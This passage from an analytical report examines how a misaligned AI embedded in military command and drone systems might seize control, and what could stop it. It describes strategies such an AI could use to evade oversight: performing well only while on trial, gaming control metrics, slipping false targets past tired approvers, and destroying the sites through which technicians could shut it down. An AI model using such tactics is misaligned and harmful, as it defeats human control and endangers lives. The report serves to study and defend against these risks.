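If the recommendations that officers do check keep turning out to be right, the officers will probably check fewer, which is a form of automation bias. The military may also give the AI more freedom. Eubank said his command was gradually expanding its AI agents' autonomy as they showed what they could do. This is a reasonable way to treat a new employee, but a misaligned AI that understood its situation would have a strong reason to do excellent work during the trial period.

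After a year or two, the headquarters may be unable to work without the AI because the analysts who once read the reports have moved to other jobs and nobody has trained replacements. An officer who doubts one of the AI's recommendations can then do little except ask the AI to explain it.

An orchestrator would remove another check. Today a staff officer may have to turn an approved target into orders for a drone crew, and the officer or the crew may notice something odd. With an orchestrator, the approved option could go straight to the drones. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) goes further and makes the commander's move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" a theme of its plan for military AI. Tadross and Jonker write for Scale AI, which is developing such systems for the military.

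Project Maven shows how the role of military software can expand. According to Klare, it began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone video for signs of militants. It grew into a system that combines many kinds of data, and by 2022 the American command for the Middle East was using it to get information on potential targets. Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, which makes Maven's current software.

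An AI that commands only by advising officers is seriously limited, because they will approve only what seems plausible to them. It could have a unit destroy the wrong building by describing it as an ammunition store. It would have far more trouble persuading officers to bomb their own headquarters or to defend a data centre against their own government, and a takeover would probably need orders like these. It might succeed if it could also deceive the officers about who the enemy was, but they could call colleagues elsewhere to check.

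An AI that could only advise would need an officer to agree to each strike, so its advice would be more useful for preparing a takeover than for carrying one out. It could recommend connecting more drones to the network, or moving a unit that might get in its way, and give sound military reasons for both. An AI that sent the orders itself or had altered the weapons' code would not need that agreement, so it would have less persuading to do.

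### Measuring how much control is left

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a way to detect when people are losing control of military AI agents. Sahoo argues that an agent that interprets ordinary language can misunderstand an instruction, unlike a drone that follows fixed waypoints. The agent may also give its own evidence more weight than its operator's, or take many small steps that add up to something irreversible. On a long mission, its actual state may increasingly differ from what the operator believes it to be. In a group, one agent's odd behaviour may trigger defensive behaviour in the others until none of them responds properly to orders.

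Sahoo's remaining failure, "correction absorption", is the most relevant to a misaligned AI. The agent acknowledges a correction but carries on much as before. To detect this, Sahoo divides the change in behaviour a correction produces by the change the operator intended. If a commander tells a drone to stop watching a site and it moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, the ratio is 0.4.

There is one measure for each of the six failures. Sahoo scales them so that 1 is best and takes the lowest as the control quality score:

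CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Using the lowest measure as the overall score prevents good results on some measures from hiding a bad one. In Sahoo's invented example, an enemy feeds false data to eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. At the worst moment, the six measures are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. If the system used their average, 0.78, it would only increase monitoring. Because it uses the minimum, 0.58, it restricts the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the beliefs of the drone that had resisted correction, and control returns to normal 17 minutes after the low point.

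The numbers in this example do not come from a real test, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration and could overload operators. A patient AI might also defeat some of them. One measure compares the agent's stated confidence in an assessment with the operator's, so an agent could score well by stating whatever the operator already believed. Sahoo also proposes sending small test corrections disguised as routine commands, but an AI that obeyed every command until it acted against its operators would pass all of these tests.

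Sahoo's "irreversibility budget" is more promising because it doesn't require the AI to be honest. Each action has a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must stop for human approval once its total reaches a limit. In Sahoo's example, each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25. If the drones were armed and each strike scored 1, the group could make at most 25 strikes before stopping. Single-use FPV drones would never reach their individual limits, so only the group's limit would matter. The limit would also have to run on equipment the AI couldn't alter, even through code it had written.

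### Military caution and the pressure to deploy

One counterargument is that armies care more about obedience than almost any other organization. A weapon that ignores orders can kill its own side, so commanders have good reason to test it thoroughly and reject it if it fails. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight for Agent Network. Some Pentagon officials also want to restrict language models to translating commands for drone swarms.

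Kempkey and colleagues examine whether war could overcome this caution. They study conflicts in which at most one side is a great power, such as Russia's war against Ukraine. Delay is damaging in such a war, they argue, so an army may deploy a model before anyone has made it safe. The army may then give the model more information, more power and more freedom to act without human approval, especially if a long war has left it short of capable staff. If the model misbehaves, outsiders may not find out or may be unable to tell that a rogue AI is responsible. Even if they can, there may be no safe way to reach the machines and shut them down.

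They describe this as the most speculative part of their paper and don't try to estimate the risk. The whole argument depends on the smaller powers getting AI capable enough to be dangerous. They accept that war could instead make armies more careful, since a mistake may be disastrous, and that making a model safe may reduce its performance only slightly. They are also unsure whether war adds much to the pressure that competition in AI would create anyway.

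The American programmes give some support to this last doubt, because they suggest that even a rich country with strong institutions may hurry to adopt military AI without being in a desperate war. Goussac and Boulanin attribute the rush to buy military AI to strategic competition and lessons from current wars. Hegseth has promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the October conference that the military can't avoid the technology "because of potential fears".

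The argument from military testing is strongest for the narrow software that most autonomous weapons now use. It is weaker for general-purpose models. Horowitz and Kahn noted that these are much harder to test, and such models may also behave well only during tests. According to Jacobs, Horowitz thinks the United States needs military AI to stay competitive, even though it is difficult to verify that such models are reliable and secure.

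Armies sometimes want AI agents to act with little supervision. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes an Army Cyber Command project called ECHOTRIBBLE, which seeks agents that can enter an enemy's network, copy themselves to other devices and then erase themselves. Operators could set what and where the agents attack, but according to the project's page, an agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The agents should also report back as little as possible, presumably because messages could give them away. An army that used such an agent would therefore have little chance to check whether it was following orders. It isn't publicly known whether the project has produced a working tool.

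The number of agents also makes them difficult to monitor. A Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own. Goussac and Boulanin argue that militaries need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently. They found it difficult to establish how states apply their responsible AI commitments when buying AI.

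For now, the agents' mistakes may encourage caution. Defense One cites a 2025 argument by Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, that language models can't avoid errors on tasks that need more computation than they can perform. It also reports that one company's agent wiped a live database. Officers who have seen an agent fail this way have a reason to keep checking its work. That reason will weaken as the agents become more competent, even if nobody has learned more about their goals.

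## Human approval as a barrier

When critics object to AI in American command systems, Pentagon officials reply that a human is always in the loop. If a person had to approve every strike and could tell a sound recommendation from a bad one, a misaligned AI inside a headquarters could plan attacks but not carry them out. The protection this gives depends on what the rules require, whether anything enforces them, and how well people judge what a machine shows them.

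### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it, attacking, and checking the result. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon acts by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it.

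| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What a misaligned AI must do to strike |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No strike | Deceive the approver or bypass the approval step |
| On the loop | The strike goes ahead | Keep the supervisor from noticing in time, or cut the link that carries the stop order |
| Out of the loop | The strike goes ahead | Nothing more, once the weapon is active |

If the supervisor is asleep, overworked or cut off, a weapon that needs human approval can't fire, but a weapon with a human on the loop loses its only check. Jamming has the same effect, unless the makers have programmed the on-the-loop weapon to stop when it loses contact.

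Campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control", a stricter standard that has no agreed definition. Most versions require the person to understand how the weapon behaves, know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and have time to stop it. An officer who taps "approve" beside a row of coordinates is in the loop but has little meaningful control. By contrast, a captain who fires a well-understood anti-ship missile into an otherwise empty stretch of sea may have considerable control, even if the missile selects the ship.

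### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation, judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and decide to deploy it. The weapon can then operate autonomously. Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

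Officials often describe the policy as stricter than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive doesn't require this, though it may be American practice. The same official promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical. Commanders could therefore stop requiring human approval of each strike for some weapons without breaking any rule.

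The Pentagon has begun to plan for such a change. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News described it in late June, in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". In this report's terms, humans would move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also suggests that the speed of future wars, and progress by adversaries, may require "completely autonomous systems".

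The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for their orders. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but supplies none. Its chapter about the future doesn't authorize any weapon, since new systems still have to pass the reviews in Directive 3000.09. But armies train and buy according to what they expect to need. Bloomberg's report appeared on the day the Pentagon launched Agent Network, its set of AI advisers for commanders, and promised that humans would make every targeting decision. That promise concerns the present system, so it doesn't strictly conflict with a chapter about later ones.

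The directive is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated directive is publicly known, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update would contain. Military AI must respect the chain of command, which the White House defines as a succession of individuals, so an AI could not hold a place in it. Military AI must also be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action, as a supervisor on the loop does. The memorandum does not call for human approval before a strike, and much of it is about adopting AI faster.

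Congress may write limits on military AI into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also make some of the directive's testing requirements law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. But NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what the human judgment would involve, so the phrase would be as vague in law as it is in the directive.

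There is some evidence on how closely people follow softer guidance. In October 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, and supervision on the loop requires such monitoring. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The sample is small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

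### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic tried to require human approval by contract. It had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, which would have included autonomous weapons because American policy does not prohibit them.

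Neither side gave way, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms linked to foreign adversaries. In his formal decision on 3 March, he found that Claude's presence in military systems posed a significant risk and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in military work.

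The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In the first rulings, a federal court in California stopped the administration from enforcing the broader ban, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Pentagon's exclusion stand during the case. The Washington judges weighed what they saw as mainly financial harm to Anthropic against wartime procurement, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

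The final rulings in the two courts also split, because the statutes define the risk differently. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation. That statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract was not an adversary. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works, and the majority thought Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered honest and open enforcement of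 restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies may still use it. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic's limit would have kept Claude out of one kind of weapon, which is some protection whatever Claude's goals are. But it still allowed the advisory work through which Claude could influence officers' decisions. A trained refusal also works only if the training has worked, and a misaligned AI is by definition one whose training has gone wrong. The Pentagon's preferred terms offered no more protection, because a requirement that uses be lawful would not restrain a misaligned AI.

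The presidential memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. If Claude or a rival model then began to misbehave inside a command system, its maker could not shut it down remotely, even though the maker might be the first to understand what was wrong. But an intruder, or a misaligned AI already at work inside the company, could also use any channel that lets the company disable or change military AI. Closing that channel makes it harder to seize control of these systems, but leaves the military solely responsible for noticing problems.

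### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2025, 42 of its members said jointly that they were ready to negotiate from a draft by government experts. A year later the experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

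The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to settle that. It ended on 21 November with a compromise under which the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

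About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, and in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 had backed a call for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia also raised procedural objections that forced several meetings to be cancelled. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want autonomous drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua.

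A treaty could still reduce the danger from a misaligned AI, because it would affect which weapons exist. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. An AI would have fewer useful weapons to take over in a country that had never built the banned ones. A treaty that only required human control over weapons would do less, because many countries could comply with a fleet of remotely piloted drones and an approval screen.

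### A rule and a lock

Directives, contracts and treaties are rules for people. An officer who must approve each strike will normally follow that rule, and may face a court martial for breaking it. None of this restrains a program. If the software can launch a drone without approval, the requirement to ask first exists only in its instructions, which a misaligned AI might ignore.

A lock physically prevents a strike unless someone supplies something the software doesn't have. American nuclear weapons have carried coded locks, called permissive action links, since the 1960s. Most cheap drones have to be armed by hand, which works as a cruder lock, but automatic launchers would remove it.

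A confirmation button may rely only on a line of code that waits for a stored value to change from "no" to "yes". An AI that can edit that code, or log in under an officer's name, can change the value itself without human approval.

A real lock for drones could use digital signatures. Suppose each approving officer carries a small device with a secret key that never leaves it. When the officer approves a strike, the device signs a short message giving the target area, the number of drones and when permission expires. A chip in each drone checks the signature and connects the detonator only if the signature is valid and the drone is inside the area. An AI with full control of the command server could write such a message but couldn't sign it.

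This would work only if the chip rejected software updates, because otherwise whoever controls the update server could remove the check. The officer's device also needs its own screen, or the AI could display one target on the officer's computer and send another to the device for signing. Drones that lose their radio link in flight need permission before launch, so the signed area has to be wide enough for the target to move, and the drone may attack anything inside it. Armies would also have to distribute keys to thousands of people during a war, a task that helped delay the encryption of Predator video for years. Commanders would want an emergency override, which an intruder would look for first.

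### Approving the wrong strike

Even a perfect lock guarantees only that a person approved the strike. A misaligned AI might want to destroy a communications site through which technicians could shut it down. It could show an officer a genuine photograph of an enemy command post, a plausible summary of intercepted messages, and the coordinates of the communications site. If the officer couldn't tell from the screen that the photograph was taken somewhere else and approved the strike, the lock would open as designed.

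People have approved strikes on the wrong targets without anyone deceiving them. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit an elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop. If that was true of this strike, whoever approved it did not correct the label. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and flags anything odd for a person to check.

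That kind of check is good at catching accidental errors, because they don't adapt to the people looking for them. In the example in the previous section, officers had time to examine 72% of an AI's 200 daily recommendations. If one was wrong by accident, it had a 28% chance of escaping examination. A misaligned AI that had learned which cases the officers tended to skip could put a false recommendation among those, raising the chance that it escaped to perhaps close to 100%. The AI could also wait for a night when half the staff were ill and fewer recommendations would be examined.

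The officer's best protection is information that the AI has not handled, which could come from a call to a unit near the target or a separate reconnaissance flight. Getting this information takes time, and it becomes harder as headquarters route all their reports through one system. A second approver adds little protection if both approvers rely on the same information from the AI.

### Evidence on automation bias

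Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated it with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were fully reliable.

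Trained soldiers have made similar mistakes in combat, where far more is at stake than for students in a laboratory. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

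A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. Allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the war while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, so nearly everything that crossed a Patriot's radar was friendly. Even a low rate of false alarms therefore puts friendly aircraft at risk, and a crew that trusts the label on the screen will fire at some of them.

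In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, on Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers' checks had suggested that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

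If the officers were right, one person working eight hours a day could have checked the whole list in 26 days. An error rate of 10% would have put about 3,700 people on it by mistake, and checking that the target was a man would have removed only a few of them. The evidence is testimony from a handful of unnamed people, which doesn't show how common such brief checks were.

People's trust in AI advice varies with how much they know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who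 knew most. If soldiers are like the general public in this respect, a short introductory course could make them worse approvers than no course.

In all of these cases the machine made an unintended error or the experimenters introduced one. An AI trying to mislead people could also choose when to do it and invent supporting evidence, which the Patriot did not do. People who miss unintended errors would probably do no better against such an AI, but the size of any difference is unknown.

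### How many approvers a mass strike needs

Approval also has to keep pace with the weapons. Suppose an army wants to make N strikes within a time T, and a person spends a time s on each. One person can complete T / s checks, rounded down to a whole number, so the number of approvers needed is

A = N / ⌊T / s⌋, rounded up

For 1,000 strikes in five minutes at 20 seconds each, one person can check 15 strikes and the army needs 67 people.

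| Time per check | Checks per person in five minutes | Approvers for 1,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15 | 67 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 200 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 500 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 1,000 |

Sixty-seven people is a small staff for an attack of that size, so an army can't cite a shortage of approvers as a reason to drop approval altogether. Careful approval is harder to staff. If each check took five minutes, the army would need as many approvers as drones, which would defeat much of the purpose of autonomy.

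Having many approvers also makes a large deception harder, if they judge independently. Suppose a misaligned AI submits 1,000 false targets and each check has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of exposing a false target. The chance that all 1,000 pass is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, the first refusal comes at the hundredth strike, about 40 seconds after the start. But a refusal stops only one strike. If the officer who refused needs two more minutes to convince someone to halt the rest, the other officers will have approved more than 500 strikes by then. If a refusal automatically froze every pending strike, they would have approved about 130.

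Armies would dislike an automatic freeze because one nervous officer could halt an attack that soldiers were depending on. The calculation also assumes that the approvers decide independently. If the AI had persuaded the whole headquarters that an enemy attack was under way, 67 people might approve everything.

According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Most campaigns are slower. If each check took 20 minutes, 14 people on duty at a time, or 42 across three shifts, could have examined every attack. That is a modest number of staff, so officers who rush their checks at that pace do so because of how the headquarters is organized and what its commanders reward.

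### Horowitz's worry and two proposed remedies

Horowitz worries more about commanders trusting decision aids too much than about weapons getting out of control. Autonomous weapons need a special review, but software that only recommends targets can reach a headquarters with much less scrutiny. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about changes to Directive 3000.09 and would like Congress to pass a law requiring that a human decide on the use of force.

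A law that puts a human in charge of the decision still depends on that person's judgment, which automation bias weakens and the law does not necessarily improve.

One proposal is a minimum review time, such as five minutes between opening a file and approving the strike. This would have ruled out 20-second checks, and it is easy to enforce with a clock on separate hardware. But an approver can wait out the five minutes without reading the file. Defences against incoming missiles may have less than a minute to respond, so the rule would need exceptions, and the AI might have some influence over what counted as an incoming attack. A minimum time is more useful when approvers have a second source to consult while they wait.

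Another proposal is to certify the approvers or the software. Airports test luggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into real X-ray scans. A military could similarly plant false targets among real ones and withdraw the licence of an approver who approves too many of them. Someone outside the AI's reach would have to plant the false targets, because an AI that prepared the target files could recognize the tests and make them easy to spot. Approvers would then score well and trust their own judgment more than they should.

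CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Horowitz and Kahn would exclude advisory tools from that category. The CSIS approach would subject at least some of this software to the reviews that drones and missiles already face, which should expose ordinary faults such as an outdated list of buildings. The reviews would be less useful against an AI that behaved well until it was certified, and any certificate would in effect lapse each time the supplier replaced the model.

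## What a force of commandeered drones could and could not do

The fourth premise of the argument is that command of a large drone force would be enough for a misaligned AI to take over. One day of successful attacks would not be enough, because humans could still take back power afterwards.

In Karnofsky's shortcut, drones only have to protect a headquarters. An AI that relied on force alone would have to do five jobs, and drones suit some of them far better than others.

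| Job | What drones offer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Killing or coercing leaders | Precise attacks on people in the open | Reach into shelters, and any hold over a successor |
| Disabling rival forces | Surprise attacks on parked aircraft, vehicles and radars | Range, and the numbers for a long war |
| Guarding data centres and power plants | Cheap defence against ground troops and other drones | Protection from missiles and high-flying aircraft |
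| Holding territory | Open ground that is deadly to cross | Endurance without people to service them |
| Keeping the AI's economy running | Some deliveries | The ability to repair, manufacture or generate power |

### Range, crews and supplies

A commandeered drone can attack only targets within range of where its owners left it. FPV drones at the Ukrainian front could hit nearby trenches and supply roads, but only the much scarcer long-range drones could reach Kyiv or Moscow, which are hundreds of kilometres away.

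The AI would also need the crews who charge, arm and launch the drones. If it sent false targets through a battle-management system, the crews might work for it until they noticed. Ukrainian crews fly an estimated 10,000 to 28,000 strike missions a day. At that rate, crews who took six hours to notice would fly between 2,500 and 7,000 missions for the AI. It would then have only the drones already in the air and any that could launch without help. Human allies could replace the crews, but training them would take time. Russia recently shortened its training for drone operators from three months to two, according to Portal Obronny.

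Even with willing crews, the drones would soon run out. If the AI holds a stock S and uses u drones a day, the stock lasts

D = S / u

days. At the crews' present pace, Ukraine's estimated stock of 450,000 to 820,000 drones would last between 16 and 82 days. A sudden mass attack would use the drones up faster. To replace them, the AI would need factories, workers and a supply of Chinese motors and magnets, all while at war.

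Weather is a smaller limit. Strong wind, ice and fog can ground small drones or blind their cameras. Ukraine's claimed drone strikes were lowest in January and February 2026, at about 105,000 a month, and nearly doubled by June, but growing deliveries probably explain much of that rise, so the effect of winter is unclear. A human army can often wait for better weather, but an AI whose data centres were under attack might not be able to.

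### What Ukraine's casualty claims imply

The best available evidence of what drones achieve in large numbers comes from Ukraine's own counts. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), claims that over a million verified drone strikes killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russian soldiers between January and mid-July. A month earlier, the ministry claimed 800,000 strikes and 167,000 casualties in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) gives totals of 819,737 strikes and more than 240,000 casualties for 2025.

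No outsider has confirmed these numbers, and TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* cautions that battlefield figures like these are hard to verify independently during a war. Kabachynskyi (2026) explains that a strike must pass a check before it counts, but Ukraine runs the checks. Its units also have a reason to overreport, because each verified strike earns points they can exchange for new drones and other equipment.

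| Period | Claimed strikes | Claimed killed or seriously wounded | Strikes per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 819,737 | 240,000 | 3.4 |
| January to mid-June 2026 | 800,000 | 167,000 | 4.8 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 1,000,000 | 193,500 | 5.2 |

If Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, it had built about 5.4 million by mid-July, or 28 for each casualty. At the analysts' figure of 5.5 million a year, it had built 15 for each casualty. But not all of those drones were used in attacks. Some were still in storage, crews lost others in training, and many carry cameras or supplies instead of explosives. Many strikes also hit vehicles, depots or other drones, so a strike that caused no casualty may still have succeeded.

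The number of flights per casualty is a better guide. With 5.2 strikes per casualty and the 30–80% accuracy reported for FPV drones, Ukraine needed roughly 6.5 to 17 flights for each soldier killed or badly wounded. An AI that used all 820,000 drones at that rate would cause between 48,000 and 126,000 casualties. That would be a catastrophe, but even the higher figure is only about 6% of the roughly two million active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces alone.

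Russia's experience suggests that an army can absorb such losses. By Ukraine's count, drones killed or seriously wounded more than 430,000 Russian soldiers between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, and Russia kept fighting. The ministry says that by mid-June Ukrainian drone operators had put 12,500 more Russians out of action in 2026 than Russia had recruited. Even if that is true, half a year of the most intensive drone warfare in history reduced Russia's forces only slightly.

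Strikes also seem to be causing fewer casualties on average. Between the two announcements of 2026, Ukraine claimed about 200,000 more strikes but only 26,500 more casualties, or about 7.5 strikes per casualty. Russian soldiers may have become better at hiding, Ukrainian crews may be attacking more equipment, or a single month's figures could be unusual. If soldiers are adapting, an AI with twice as many drones would cause less than twice the harm.

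All these figures describe soldiers who expect an attack and spend much of their time under cover. A first strike on unwarned troops would probably cause more casualties per drone. Casualties are also a crude measure, since losing one headquarters may matter more than losing a thousand soldiers.

### Counter-drone defences

Russia's long-range raids on Ukraine show how many drones a prepared country can stop. *Russian attacks across Ukraine injure 30 over past day* (Terajima, 2026) reports the Ukrainian air force's claim that it shot down 161 of 186 attack drones (87%) on the night before 22 November. Four nights later it stopped 87 of 113 (77%), according to *Russian Federation attacked Ukraine with ballistic missiles; 87 of 113 drones neutralized* (UNN, 2026).

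The second raid suggests that speed helps the attacker. Ukraine stopped 52 of the 76 jet-powered drones (68%) but 35 of the other 37 (95%). Both totals include decoys, and several drones were still in the air when the air force published its count, so these percentages are approximate.

An AI that attacked Ukraine might therefore lose around four-fifths of its long-range drones before they reached a target. It would meet less resistance in most other countries, because few have a defence like Ukraine's, which combines aircraft, missiles, jammers, mobile gun crews and interceptors, with crews that practise almost every night. An AI with access to military networks might also take command of the interceptors, or give their crews false information about where the drones were heading.

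### Leaders and rival forces

Drones can kill a leader who appears in the open, but governments have successors ready. The AI would gain power only if the next leader obeyed it, and a killing that everyone blamed on an AI would give that leader strong reason to fight back.

Coercion could be more useful, because a frightened president might order an army to stand down. But the threat has to last, because a leader who moves to a shelter is much harder to reach and can wait if the AI's drones will run out in a few weeks. The generals would also have to obey an order they might suspect was forced, and an AI could hardly threaten every officer who might refuse it.

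The most encouraging precedent for an attacker facing rival forces is Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine's drones had a short range, so Ukraine smuggled them into Russia and launched them near airfields, some of which were thousands of kilometres from the front. The cheap drones damaged or destroyed long-range bombers that cost far more.

Spiderweb also shows how much human help such an attack can need. Zelensky said that it took more than 18 months to prepare and used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. An AI could replace the pilots if it had communication links to the drones, but it would still need people to move and hide them. It would also need to carry out many such operations at once, since the first would put every other country on guard. If it prepared 20 and each had an independent 10% chance of discovery (an invented figure), the chance that all of them stayed secret would be 0.9²⁰,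 or about 12%.

If an army had delegated command to an AI, the AI would have less need to smuggle drones. The army may already keep drones on the same bases as the aircraft, where nobody would find their presence suspicious. Concealment is the greatest advantage that delegation gives an AI, and it took Ukraine a year and a half to arrange.

Even a very successful surprise attack would leave some forces untouched. Spiderweb did not end Russia's air campaign, and Russia was still launching ballistic missiles at Ukraine in November 2026. Nuclear-armed submarines at sea are beyond the reach of nearly all drones. A government could lose many of its airfields and still destroy a data centre.

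### Whether drones favour the defender

In online forums, people who worry about AI and people who work in defence have argued for years about whether drones help attackers or defenders. If drones favour defenders, they would help an AI attempting a takeover to keep a headquarters but not to conquer its neighbours.

The usual argument that drones favor the defender is that an attacker has to move. Drones watch the ground so closely that an army cannot gather for an assault unseen, while defenders can stay hidden in prepared positions. In the replies to RussellThor's forum post *Drone Wars Endgame* (2024), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that drones in Ukraine spot every assault building up miles before it reaches the front. An attacker who destroys a position must then bring people, vehicles and supplies forward to use it, exposing them all to the defender's drones.

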